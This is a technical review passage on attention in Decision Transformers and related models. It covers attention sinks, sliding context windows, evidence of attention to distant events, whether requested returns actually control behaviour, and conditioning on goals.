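If attention weights don't have to sum to one, a model can solve the same task without putting any weight on the marker. Results from trained models were consistent with the theory. Averaged over 1,000 test sequences, the softmax model had a strong attention sink, and a model that replaced softmax with a function that can output zeros had none.

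The theorem applies to a head that is useful only some of the time. If a head were never useful, training could shrink its value matrix, and its attention weights would no longer matter.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also slow the effect of repeated averaging, which makes the vectors at different positions increasingly alike, by keeping some heads inactive. In Gemma 7B, changing one word altered the other positions' vectors much more when the opening marker was missing. If they are right, sinks should be stronger in deeper models and in those trained on longer contexts. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, about 80% of heads have a strong sink.

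#### How GPT-2 marks its first token

GPT-2, whose architecture the Decision Transformer uses, identifies the first token by its position. Its heads add a constant vector $b_Q$ to every query, so the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ contains the term

$$\frac{b_Q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

which does not depend on $i$. A key that points in the same direction as $b_Q$ therefore attracts attention from every row. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first position's key does so in most of the deeper layers, because the first feed-forward network greatly enlarges a few entries of that position's vector.

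They changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each sequence put on the first token, using 300 sequences of 40 tokens. Uniform attention would give 3.4%.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's content set to zero | 56.1% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 1.7% |
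| Constant query vectors set to zero | 25.1% |
| All position vectors removed | 9.9% |

Removing the content changed almost nothing, but replacing the position vector eliminated the sink. Sinks also occur in models that lack at least one of these components, so those models must produce them differently.

#### A sink that still affects the output

A sink can affect a model's performance even when its specific content is irrelevant. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined a robot policy that generates 50 future actions at a time from camera images and a written instruction. The marker at the start of the input receives up to 78% of the attention in one layer, where its value vector is about a seventeenth as long as a typical image token's. Replacing this value vector with one from another observation left the number of successful episodes at 107 out of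 250. Setting it to zero raised the number to 140, and in a second run the gain was 6 percentage points.

The marker therefore adds roughly the same vector whatever the robot sees. Zeroing removes that constant contribution, so a change in behaviour after zeroing does not show that the model was using the token's content. Replacement is the better test of whether the model uses that content.

Zheng and colleagues also rejected an earlier claim that the first and last of the 50 action tokens are attention sinks. Together, these two tokens receive 5.4% of the attention among actions, compared with 4.0% under uniform attention. They traced the excess to position encoding and found that the two tokens' value vectors were of ordinary length.

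An explicit sink does not always replace the implicit one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a large language model with a learned sink that could absorb unneeded attention. The sink did so in some heads, but in others the first real token still received most of that attention.

### Whether Decision Transformers have sinks

No published study appears to have measured attention sinks in a Decision Transformer. A common measure is the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 30%:

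$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(l,h)}_{i1} > 0.3\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each and $n$ the number of tokens. The bracket contains a column average, so short inputs inflate it. With the 8 tokens available at the third timestep of an episode, uniform attention already gives 34%, and every head would count as having a sink. With a full window of 59 tokens, the measure is usable.

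The published maps offer only indirect evidence about attention sinks. The near-uniform Walker2d maps in *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* do not suggest a dominant first token. Wang and colleagues did not measure the first token's weight or the length of its value vector for their Hopper and HalfCheetah maps. However, they tested a Decision Transformer whose mask blocks the older returns, including the first token of every full window, and it performed slightly better than the original. The model therefore does not need those returns, although a sink could have moved to another token.

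An attention sink would be less useful in the locomotion model than in a large language model. The locomotion model has three layers and a short context, so its vectors are unlikely to become too similar. A head could also attend to its own token by default instead of to a sink, as the Markov heads in GPT-2 do.

The locomotion model also cannot form an attention sink the way GPT-2 does, because its timestep vectors count from the start of the episode and don't mark the first position in the context window. However, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the causal mask keeps the first token from receiving information from any other token, which makes its vector distinctive after the first layer. A sink could therefore form in the second or third layer. In the Atari code, the position vectors do mark the first position, so a sink like GPT-2's is possible.

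### What remains after the window slides

Once an episode runs longer than the context, the first token in the context is no longer the originally requested return. The table shows this for a Hopper episode of 1,000 steps with $K = 20$, a requested return of 3,600 before scaling and, for simplicity, a constant reward of 3.6 per step.

| Current step | Visible steps | First visible return | Latest return |
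|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 1–20 | 3,600 | 3,531.6 |
| 21 | 2–21 | 3,596.4 | 3,528 |
| 500 | 481–500 | 1,872 | 1,803.6 |
| 1,000 | 981–1,000 | 72 | 3.6 |

The original return token and the first state are visible for 20 of the 1,000 decisions. For the other 980, the request survives only in the updated returns:

$$R_t = R_1 - \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} r_{t'}$$

This does not determine $R_1$ unless the total reward so far is also known. At step 500, a request for 3,600 with 1,796.4 already earned leaves 1,803.6. A request for 3,000 with 1,196.4 earned leaves the same amount. If the visible states, actions and rewards are also the same, the model must output the same action in both cases. It doesn't need the original request, because the timestep vector and the latest return indicate how much reward remains to be earned and when.

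Events before the context window can also affect the current state, for example by changing the robot's speed. The model receives no other information from before the window, because it recomputes every vector from the visible tokens at each step.

The sliding window limits what an attention map averaged over the whole episode can show. Even a head that put all its attention on the original return token during the first 20 steps would add only 2 percentage points to the average over 1,000 steps. A bright first column in such an average mostly reflects attention to returns from 19 steps earlier. Training also uses windows from throughout the recorded episodes, so the first return in a training window is usually from mid-episode.

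A longer context is worthwhile only if older events help with the task. Bhargava and colleagues found that increasing the context length improved the Decision Transformer's results on Atari but not on D4RL.

### The key and the door

For Key-to-Door, Chen and colleagues used the entire episode as the context, so picking up the key in the first room always stays in the context. They trained on episodes of random actions. With 10,000 of these episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of test episodes, compared with 13.3% for Conservative Q-learning.

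The attention map comes from a modified model that predicts returns as well as actions and does not receive the first return. Chen and colleagues overlaid the attention weights from all timesteps of one successful episode. The weights peak near the steps where the agent picks up the key and reaches the door.

Overlaying the rows favours early events because more rows can attend to them, so the causal mask could account for some of the peak at the key. The mask is less likely to explain the peak at the door, which the agent reaches near the end, when few rows remain that can attend to it.

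Attending to the key should help the modified model, which must estimate the chance of a reward while the agent is in the empty middle room. That chance depends on whether the agent has the key. Chen and colleagues averaged these estimates separately for episodes with each of three outcomes and found that the model updated them as events occurred. Unless the state shows whether the agent is carrying the key, the model must have obtained this information through attention.

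The ordinary model can reach its high success rate without the same memory. In the training data, a return-to-go of 1 in the last room occurs only when the agent has already picked up the key, so the current state and the latest return-to-go are enough to predict the move towards the door. Behaviour cloning trained only on successful episodes did just as well, at 95.1%. There is therefore better evidence that attention to the key helps predict reward than that it helps choose actions.

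### Earlier turns in counselling sessions

A Decision Transformer for counselling also attends more to earlier positions, although the cause is less clear. In *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy* (Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, 2024), the model recommends the next topic for a counsellor to discuss. Each state represents a pair of conversational turns, each action is one of eight topics, and the reward estimates how well patient and counsellor are working together. The model has three layers with one head each and normally takes 20 timesteps as input.

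Gunal and colleagues aggregated the last layer's attention by timestep. Earlier positions received more weight, whether the researchers counted from the start of the session or from the start of the model's input. They suggest that some starting point in the context may be key to the model's predictions.

The causal mask could produce the same pattern. If the totals include every row of the attention map, a model whose 59 tokens each attend equally to themselves and all earlier tokens would give the first timestep 19.5% of the weight and the last about 0.1%. Gunal and colleagues do not mention correcting for this and do not compare the trained model with an untrained one. Counting from the start of the session may add to the bias, because only long sessions have late turns.

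Their test of context length also gives little evidence that the model needs the oldest turns. With the combined reward score, the correlation between predicted and actual topics was 0.403 with 15 timesteps and 0.361 with 20. The longer context did better with one of the other reward scores, so the oldest five timesteps sometimes help, but the position of the attention alone does not show when.

### Key-frames in Minecraft

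VPT, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, provides better evidence that heads can follow particular events, though it is not conditioned on returns. Its developers trained it on videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined its four layers of 16 heads. Making the pickaxe takes at least three minutes, but the model's memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

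Their plots show time along the horizontal axis and position in memory along the vertical axis. A head that always attends to the same place in memory, such as a sink at the oldest frame, produces a horizontal line. Attention to a particular frame produces a diagonal line, because that frame becomes older with each step. The plots contain both kinds of line. One head in the third layer follows particular past frames for much of the episode, but switches to the latest frame when the agent looks up to chop the logs above it.

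Across all 64 heads, the strongest attention goes to the last three or four frames and to a few older key-frames, such as the moment when the agent destroys a block and the message that appears after it makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that such frames help the agent recognise which part of the task it is doing, but they call this speculative. Their plot shows the largest weight that any head gave to each frame, which emphasises isolated peaks.

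The researchers also inserted a picture of the inventory screen for one frame, and a head in the first layer attended mainly to that frame for as long as it remained in memory. Since they chose when the frame appeared, this shows that content can attract attention. Position matters for other heads, one of which continued to attend to every fourth frame even when all the frames were identical.

When Jucys and colleagues erased the agent's memory at every step, it could barely chop one log. The agent therefore needs its memory, but the experiment doesn't show whether the key-frames matter for the task, because erasing everything also removes the latest frames. Masking only the older frames would test this.

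In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in a model that generates a whole plan at once. Some heads attended to key steps in the plan, and others to steps a fixed distance earlier. In a kitchen task, that distance was about 25 simulation steps, whether the plan specified every step or every fourth one. The researchers did not alter the attention to test its effect.

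### Single episodes and averages

The evidence for attention to distant events comes from samples of very different kinds.

| Finding | Basis of the attention map | Related experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Key-to-Door: key and door | one successful episode | none on attention |
| Counselling: earlier positions | aggregate over inputs | separate models with shorter contexts |
| VPT: latest frame and key-frames | one episode plotted, with similar patterns reported in others | altered frames and erased memory |
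| Hopper and HalfCheetah | average over 1,000 steps | older returns blocked |

A single episode can show that a model attends to an event, but not how often it does so. The Key-to-Door attention map needs repeating on many episodes, including failures in which the agent never picks up the key. The VPT finding is stronger because Jucys and colleagues report consistent patterns across episodes and could trigger the attention by inserting a frame.

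Averages by distance have the opposite weakness, because they spread attention to events across many distances and can make it look uniform. Suppose an important event happens every 20 steps, and a head gives the latest one 60% of its weight and divides the rest evenly among the other timesteps. Each distance then averages about 5%, almost the same as under uniform attention. The averaged Hopper and HalfCheetah maps therefore cannot rule out heads that attend to events.

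## Attention to returns-to-go and control by the requested return

The return-to-go can affect the action only through attention, so a model whose heads give returns little weight might act the same way whatever return is requested. A direct test is to prompt one trained model with several different returns and compare each with the return it achieves. A high benchmark score doesn't show that the requested return controls the model's behavior, because a model can score well by achieving a high return regardless of the request.

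### Missed targets on Ant

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* reports such a test on Ant, a running task with a four-legged robot, using medium-replay data, which covers a wide range of returns. If a model earns exactly the target return, the return-to-go is zero at the end of the episode. The Decision Transformer's return-to-go instead fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every target plotted. The agent kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had reached the requested return.

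The attention map seems to explain this. In the first layer, the current state token's attention, averaged over an episode, goes mostly to states, with little going to returns. The paper concludes that information about the target nearly vanishes before it reaches the action.

To measure the misses, the researchers chose seven evenly spaced targets within the range of recorded returns, leaving out the top and bottom 5%. They scaled the lowest target to 0 and the highest to 100, then averaged the absolute difference between requested and achieved returns. The Decision Transformer's error on Ant medium-replay was 23.2. The paper describes its achieved return there as constant, but a return unrelated to the request would give an error of at least

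$$\frac{50 + 33.3 + 16.7 + 0 + 16.7 + 33.3 + 50}{7} \approx 28.6$$

so the model must have responded to the request to some extent.

The map also covers only one layer of a model trained on one dataset. A later layer could still retrieve the return, and a large value vector can make up for a small weight. On Hopper's medium data, where Kim and colleagues found dips in attention at the return columns, the Decision Transformer's error was only 16.3.

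### Forcing attention onto the returns

The paper's own model removes the returns from the main sequence, so ordinary attention works only on states and actions. Two added components reintroduce the returns.

The first is a separate attention operation in which state and action tokens supply the queries and return tokens supply all the keys and values. Its weights must sum to 1 over the returns alone, so the model can't spend them on anything else. If $z_i$ is the result for token $i$ and $x_i$ is that token's vector, the update is

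$$x_i' = x_i + (1 + \lambda_i) \odot z_i, \qquad \lambda_i = W[z_i; x_i] + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The learned factor $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly the retrieved returns count in each entry of the vector.

The second component uses no attention. Two small networks turn the return token of timestep $j$ into a scale $\gamma_j$ and a shift $\beta_j$, which the model applies to the state and action vectors of the same timestep:

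$$x_j' = (1 + \gamma_j) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(x_j) + \beta_j$$

With both components, the error on Ant medium-replay fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The error fell by 44.6% averaged over twelve locomotion datasets and by 65.5% averaged over four Atari games. The paper's introduction gives these reductions as 54.9% and 34.4%, which are close to the shares of error that remained. Much of the Atari improvement comes from one game, Qbert, where the error fell from 184.1 to 40.7.

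These results seem to strongly support the attention explanation, but the paper also tested the components separately. The table shows errors on the medium-replay datasets relative to the Decision Transformer's.

| How returns reach the states and actions | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Decision Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention to returns, added without scaling | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
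| Attention to returns, with learned scaling | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Scale and shift only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Both components | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the added attention operation gives returns 100% of its weight, but the error on Hopper falls by only 1%. Learned scaling helps much more. It changes how much the retrieved information counts but leaves the attention on returns at 100%. The version with only a scale and a shift has no attention to returns, yet it beats both attention-only versions on all four tasks. How strongly the return affects the state's vector therefore seems to matter more than how much attention the return receives.

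Atari is a partial exception. On Pong, attention with learned scaling reduced the relative error to 0.59, while the scale and shift alone reduced it only to 0.91. The paper suggests that attending to several past returns helps when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them.

### A wider range of requests

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, retrained several of these models and tested them more finely. They requested at least 32 returns per task, spread from a random policy's return to an expert's, whether or not the dataset contained them. They measured error as the root mean square difference between requested and achieved normalised scores, which penalises large misses more heavily.

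On nine locomotion datasets, the Decision Transformer's average error was 21.4 and the return-aligned model's was 18.6, a reduction of only 13%. Kim and colleagues' convolution model, which has no attention, had an error of 17.9. The return-aligned model beat the Decision Transformer on eight of the nine datasets but did far worse on HalfCheetah medium-replay, with an error of 50.2 against 30.9. A model that scored about 9 whatever return was requested would have a similar error. The return-aligned model had done very well on the same dataset in the original test, which kept its requests within the recorded range, so it probably failed here because of high requests that the data could not support.

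Part of any error over this range comes from what a model is able to achieve. Suppose the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a model can score at most $c$. If it follows every request up to $c$ and stays at $c$ for the rest, its error is still

$$\sqrt{\frac{(100 - c)^3}{300}}$$

If a model always scores $c$, the error is $\sqrt{833 + (50 - c)^2}$. The table applies both formulas to HalfCheetah's medium data, using each model's benchmark score as $c$. The last row is Yang and Zhang's model.

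| Model | Score $c$ | Error if it ignores requests | Error if it follows them up to $c$ | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Return-aligned | 42.8 | 29.8 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Guided by a critic | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

On this dataset, the ordinary Decision Transformer's return barely changes with the requested return, while the return-aligned model's return follows it up to roughly the highest return that model can achieve. The original study found almost no improvement on this dataset, from 36.9 to 36.3, so this result may depend on the training run or the choice of targets.

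Yang and Zhang's model gets its control mainly from a change in training. A critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to, rates the model's actions. During training they add a random amount $\delta$ to every return in the window, which changes the predicted action from $\hat a_i$ to $\hat a_i^{\delta}$. If the critic's rating $Q$ moves in the opposite direction to the request, the model pays a penalty:

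$$L = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\!\left[\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\left(Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\right) < 0\right] \left|Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\right|$$

The average error fell to 9.0. Part of this drop comes from higher scores, as the HalfCheetah figures show, but higher scores alone do not make a model follow the requested return. Two other methods that train Decision Transformers to choose actions a critic rates highly had average benchmark scores of about 90, compared with 76 for the ordinary model. Their errors in following requests were much larger, at 34.2 and 32.8.

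Yang and Zhang also used only the requested return to control HalfCheetah's running speed. They found suitable requests for the lowest and highest speeds by trial and error, then interpolated for the speeds in between. The penalty for running at the wrong speed averaged 142 per episode for their model, 755 for the return-aligned model and 765 for the Decision Transformer, so forcing attention onto the returns made almost no difference in this test.

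### Gaps in the data

In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the Decision Transformer's missed return targets to uneven data. They removed the episodes with the highest returns from the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay datasets and then requested returns across the full range. The model often strayed from its target in return ranges where few episodes remained.

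Their remedy selects among the model's outputs without changing its attention. The model generates actions for many returns close to the requested one, estimates the value of each action, and takes the one whose estimated value is closest to the requested return. Without this selection step, the average error rose from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah's medium data and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker2d's. On Hopper it rose from 10.4 to 12.9, which was within the variation between runs.

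Low attention to returns may result from the training data. A Decision Transformer learns to predict recorded actions, and the return helps only when the rest of the input leaves the action uncertain. A robot that is already running fast is probably controlled by a good policy, and in mixed data the earlier actions also help to identify the policy. If the state and history already predict the action well, using the return does little to reduce the training loss. If someone then requests a low return at test time while the robot is running fast, the model will tend to choose actions that fit the state instead of the request. More attention to the return would not fix this unless training also taught the model how to use it.

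### Whether older returns matter

The return-aligned model attends to every return in the window, but by Wang and colleagues' argument the older ones add only past rewards, which an optimal decision doesn't need. That last step rests on how an agent updates its belief state $b_t$, the probability of each possible hidden state. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{P(o_{t+1} \mid a_t, b_t)}$$

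where $T$ is the probability of moving from one state to another and $O$ the probability of an observation. The reward appears nowhere in the update. Because the belief state is sufficient for an optimal decision, the policy can drop the older returns:

$$\pi(a_t \mid R_t,\, o_{t-K+1:t},\, a_{t-K+1:t-1})$$

In a fully observed task, the argument still holds for the returns when the data come from several policies. The history then helps to identify which policy is acting, but the reward for a given action in a given state is the same whichever policy chose it. Once the states and actions are known, the rewards therefore add no evidence about which policy is acting. Older returns would help if the recorded policy reacted to its own rewards, as a human player might by taking fewer risks once ahead.

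The argument fails in tasks where rewards carry information that observations don't. Suppose an agent can pull two levers, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time, and the screen always looks the same. After three pulls of the left lever, it is 98.5% likely to be the better one if all three paid out, and 1.5% likely if none did. The observations and actions are identical in both cases. The latest return-to-go doesn't distinguish them either, because a value of 7 could mean a request for 10 followed by three payouts or a request for 7 followed by none. For such tasks, Wang and colleagues propose adding past rewards to the observation instead of giving them separate tokens.

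### Hiding the older returns

Wang and colleagues tested the argument by changing the causal mask so that attention could not reach any return token except the latest. They compared the result with their own decoupled model, which keeps returns out of the transformer and brings in the latest one at the end through adaptive layer normalisation:

$$h' = (1 + \gamma(R_t)) \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(R_t)$$

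Here $h$ is the transformer's final vector, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, and a single linear layer computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the return. The formula is essentially the scale and shift that worked well in the return-aligned model, applied once at the end.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Older returns hidden | Decoupled model |
|---|---|---|---|
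| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
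| Average | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Hiding the older returns never changed a score by more than 1.5 points in either direction. They are therefore close to useless on the nine datasets, as the argument implies, but they also do little harm. The decoupled model gained 7.7 points on average, and nearly half of the total gain came from Hopper's medium data.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decoupled model's advantage to its attention. The Decision Transformer's attention maps for Hopper and HalfCheetah are scattered, while the decoupled model's weights lie closer to the diagonal. They infer that removing the redundant returns lets the model allocate its attention more efficiently.

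The masking test undermines that explanation. With a window of 30 timesteps, the current state token in the masked model can attend to 30 states, 29 actions and one return. In the decoupled model it can attend to the same states and actions. Neither model can attend to old returns, yet only the decoupled one improves much. On Hopper's medium data, masking adds 0.8 points and the decoupled design adds 31.1. The gain more likely comes from the new route by which the latest return reaches the action. Wang and colleagues do not report an attention map of the masked model, which would help settle this, because a tidy map with an unchanged score would rule out tidiness as the cause.

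The masking test may also let some information about old returns through. The model learns to predict an action at every timestep, so during training each state token can presumably still attend to the return from its own timestep. An older state could then take in information about its return in the first layer, and the current state could attend to that older state in the second, unless the mask also blocks this path.

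Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on the puzzle game 2048, and all three models scored 0.93. This shows that the decoupled design also works with discrete actions and random events. The player earns a reward only for making a 128 tile, so every return-to-go in the window is the same until then. The result therefore provides little evidence about tasks where past rewards carry information. The locomotion scores do not measure control either, since they do not show how each model responds to requests for lower returns.

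### Setting returns, states or actions to zero

Kim and colleagues took models already trained on Hopper's medium data and set one type of token to zero at inference. They left the current state intact, since any policy needs it. The Decision Transformer's score fell slightly in each case, and a little more when they zeroed states than when they zeroed returns or actions. Their convolution model's score did not fall without actions, but it fell by more than 40% without either returns or earlier states. They conclude that the convolution model has learned which inputs matter and the Decision Transformer has not.

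A return-to-go of zero is also a valid request for no further reward, so the result for returns can be interpreted another way. In Hopper data, values near zero occur at the end of an episode, often just before a fall. A model that follows the requested return should therefore do badly when every return token is zero, and the convolution model's large drop may reflect this more than missing information. The Decision Transformer's small drop fits the other signs that the requested return has only a weak effect on its behavior. Replacing the returns with those of another successful episode would remove the information without requesting a low return.

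Zeroing old tokens also differs from masking them, because masking removes them from the softmax, while zeroed tokens can still receive attention and pass on an unfamiliar vector. The small loss from zeroing earlier states is therefore not an exact measure of the value of the information in them.

### Requests beyond the data

Kim and colleagues also raised the requested return in steps above its default on Hopper and AntMaze. The convolution model handled unfamiliar targets far better than the Decision Transformer did. They attribute this to the convolution model having fewer parameters, which should make it less likely to overfit.

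Such tests measure how well a model performs when the requested return is unrealistic, not how closely it follows a realistic request. Kim and colleagues' main results used six targets, which went up to 20 times the default in locomotion and 100 times in AntMaze. For Hopper, 20 times the default is 72,000, or 72 after scaling. An expert earns about 3,200 in an episode, so the return-to-go falls by less than 5% over the episode. It no longer indicates how much reward remains to be earned and acts as a nearly constant request for a high return.

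Very large requests also become hard to tell apart. When $R_t$ is large, the term $W_R R_t$ dominates the return token's vector, and normalisation then removes most of the difference in size. With the locomotion code's initial weights, the tokens for requests of 1,800 and 3,600 at the same timestep have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For 36,000 and 72,000, the similarity is above 0.999, so attention to the return token passes on almost the same vector for both.

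No recorded episode includes an impossible request, so the ordinary training objective doesn't determine how the model responds to one. Yang and Zhang prove that their model should choose the action with the highest critic value in this case, assuming a fixed critic and data that cover every action in every state. Pei and colleagues' selection rule has a similar effect because it picks the candidate whose estimated value is closest to the request, which is the highest-valued candidate when all of them fall short.

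## Conditioning on goals instead of returns

A return-to-go specifies how much reward an agent should still collect, but not where it should go. In AntMaze, reaching the goal earns 1 wherever the goal is, so a return-to-go of 1 doesn't identify the destination. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ instead chooses an action $a$ from the current state $s$ and a goal $g$, usually a state to reach. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) pairs such a policy with a reward of 1 when the agent's observation exactly matches the goal and 0 otherwise.

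### Labelling trajectories in hindsight

In recorded episodes, the agent often fails to reach its goal. Hindsight labelling replaces that goal with a state the agent reached, which turns the episode into a successful example. Suppose an agent moves on a grid with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. It sets out from A1 towards C3 but runs out of time at C2.

| Timestep | Cell | Action | Return-to-go for reaching C3 | Goal in hindsight |
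|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | right | 0 | C2 |
| 2 | B1 | up | 0 | C2 |
| 3 | B2 | right | 0 | C2 |

With the original goal, the episode contains no success to copy. With C2 as the goal, it supplies three examples of how to get there. Any later state can also serve as the goal, so the action at A1 is an example of heading for B1, B2 or C2. The four cells give six pairs of a current cell and a goal, and an episode with 50 states gives 1,225. Training then minimises

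$$L = -\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g'), \qquad g' \in \{s_{t+1}, \ldots, s_T\}$$

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) imitates relabelled trajectories as if an expert had produced them. The method suits an agent that should maximise its probability of reaching the goal, but not one that should get there quickly. If an agent goes from A1 up to A2, back down to A1 and then right to B1, labelling the trajectory with the goal B1 makes the useless step up count as a correct action.

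*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) accordingly treats each trajectory as a sub-optimal demonstration of how to reach its final state. In its experiments, Q-learning outperformed cloning when both used the same relabelling. Adding cloning to Q-learning helped only when cloning was restricted to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal, as judged by the learned Q-values. Relabelling also discards information about failure. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that missing the original goal never counts as evidence against the actions taken. In the grid example, the loss does not reflect that the three moves failed to reach C3.

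### How the goal reaches the action

Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, showed that returns and goals are two cases of the same method. They compute some statistic $I(\tau)$ of what happens in the rest of a trajectory $\tau$ and train the model to predict the recorded actions from it. At test time, a person supplies the desired value $z$, and the policy should minimise the distance

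$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(I(\tau), z)\right]$$

Conditioning on the statistic $I$ gives a Decision Transformer if $I$ is the sum of future rewards, and a goal-conditioned policy if $I$ is the final state. $I$ can also be a histogram of speeds or the whole trajectory.

The form of the goal, and where it enters the model, determine whether attention has to carry it to the action.

| Form of the goal | Where it enters | Route to the action |
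|---|---|---|
| Return at every timestep | a token before each state | attention from the current state to the latest return, or to older ones |
| Goal state as a single token | the start of the context | attention back to the start, over a growing distance |
| Goal state joined to the current state | inside the state token | no attention needed |
| Example trajectory as a prompt | many tokens before the episode | attention to the relevant part of the example |
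| Signal outside the token sequence | a scale and shift applied to the final vector | no attention needed |

In the two forms that need no attention, an attention map would show no weight on the goal even if the goal fully determined the action. With a single goal token at the start, attention to the goal would look like an attention sink, and the program must keep the token in the context when the window slides.

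Conditioning on a prompt that contains an example trajectory requires the most from attention. To copy an action from the example, the model has to find a state that resembles the current one and retrieve the action that followed it. It can't get that action from the example's state token, because the causal mask prevents the token from encoding anything that comes later. In one two-layer solution, each action token in the example attends to the state before it in the first layer and stores information about that state. In the second layer, the current state token attends to the action token whose stored state matches its own.

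Furuta and colleagues instead used a second transformer that reads the example's states in reverse order and summarises what comes next. This summary replaces the return-to-go, so the main model needs to attend only to that token. They measured the distance between the model's distribution of running speeds and the example's, where lower is better. With 50 timesteps of input, the average distance across three locomotion tasks was 0.443 for this model, 0.387 for a Decision Transformer given the sum of the speeds, and 1.498 for behaviour cloning without any example. The summary therefore did nearly as well as the sum of the speeds, which was chosen in advance to suit the quantity being tested.

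Conditioning on a single number can also leave out information the model needs. In another test, Furuta and colleagues held out three target speeds from training. A Decision Transformer given the summed speed had an average distance from the target of 0.864, compared with 0.140 for a version given a histogram of speeds.

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) studied whether such conditioning needs attention. They joined the goal or the desired average reward to the current state and passed both through a feed-forward network with two hidden layers. The table gives average normalised scores.

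| Method | Input besides the state | Locomotion, 12 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | returns and history | 57.0 | 19.8 |
| Feed-forward network | desired reward | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| Feed-forward network | goal location | not tested | 53.5 |
| Cloning of the best episodes | none | 56.2 | 41.4 |

The feed-forward network nearly matched the Decision Transformer on locomotion without attention or history. Its large lead in AntMaze comes mostly from conditioning on the goal location, since it scored only 25.6 when conditioned on rewards. The AntMaze comparison is uneven because Emmons and colleagues tuned their network but ran the Decision Transformer with its default settings. They also assumed knowledge of how the reward depends on location. Cloning only the successful episodes scored 41.4 without a goal, so part of the benefit attributed to goals may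 come from learning mainly from useful behaviour.

### When one goal token is enough

If the goal stays the same throughout an episode, repeating it at every timestep adds no information. The same is true of a return-to-go when all the reward comes at the end, because no reward is subtracted from it before then. When Bhargava and colleagues moved each episode's reward to its last step, the Decision Transformer's average score barely changed, so the model did about as well with identical returns in its window as with changing ones.

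Repetition still affects how easily attention finds the goal. With 20 goal tokens, 20 states and 19 actions, uniform attention gives the goals 33.9% of the weight. With one goal token, the share is 2.5%. For $K$ identical tokens that each have score $x$, the softmax adds up

$$K e^{x} = e^{x + \ln K}$$

so a single token needs a score $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ higher to receive the same total weight as 20 copies. Scores in the untrained locomotion model differ far less than that, so training has to create the difference or compensate with larger value vectors.

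On the puzzle game 2048, where the return-to-go also stays constant until the reward arrives, the standard, masked and decoupled models of Wang and colleagues all scored 0.93, so hiding the copies did not lower the score. The models may not have needed the return much, because the board might already show whether the expert or the random player in the data was making the moves. Wang and colleagues do not report a version without returns, which would test this.

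A model whose goal changes during an episode does not necessarily need the older goal tokens. If a fixed rule computes each new goal from past observations, actions and rewards, as it does for returns-to-go, the latest goal is enough for a model that sees this history. Wang and colleagues identify an exception, in which someone outside the system sets the goals using information the model lacks. Suppose a dispatcher sends a delivery robot to shelves 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The full sequence suggests that shelf 4 comes next, which the latest goal alone would not, so the robot could approach shelf 3 from the side nearer shelf 4. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the dispatcher's information to the observations, which would make the older goals unnecessary.

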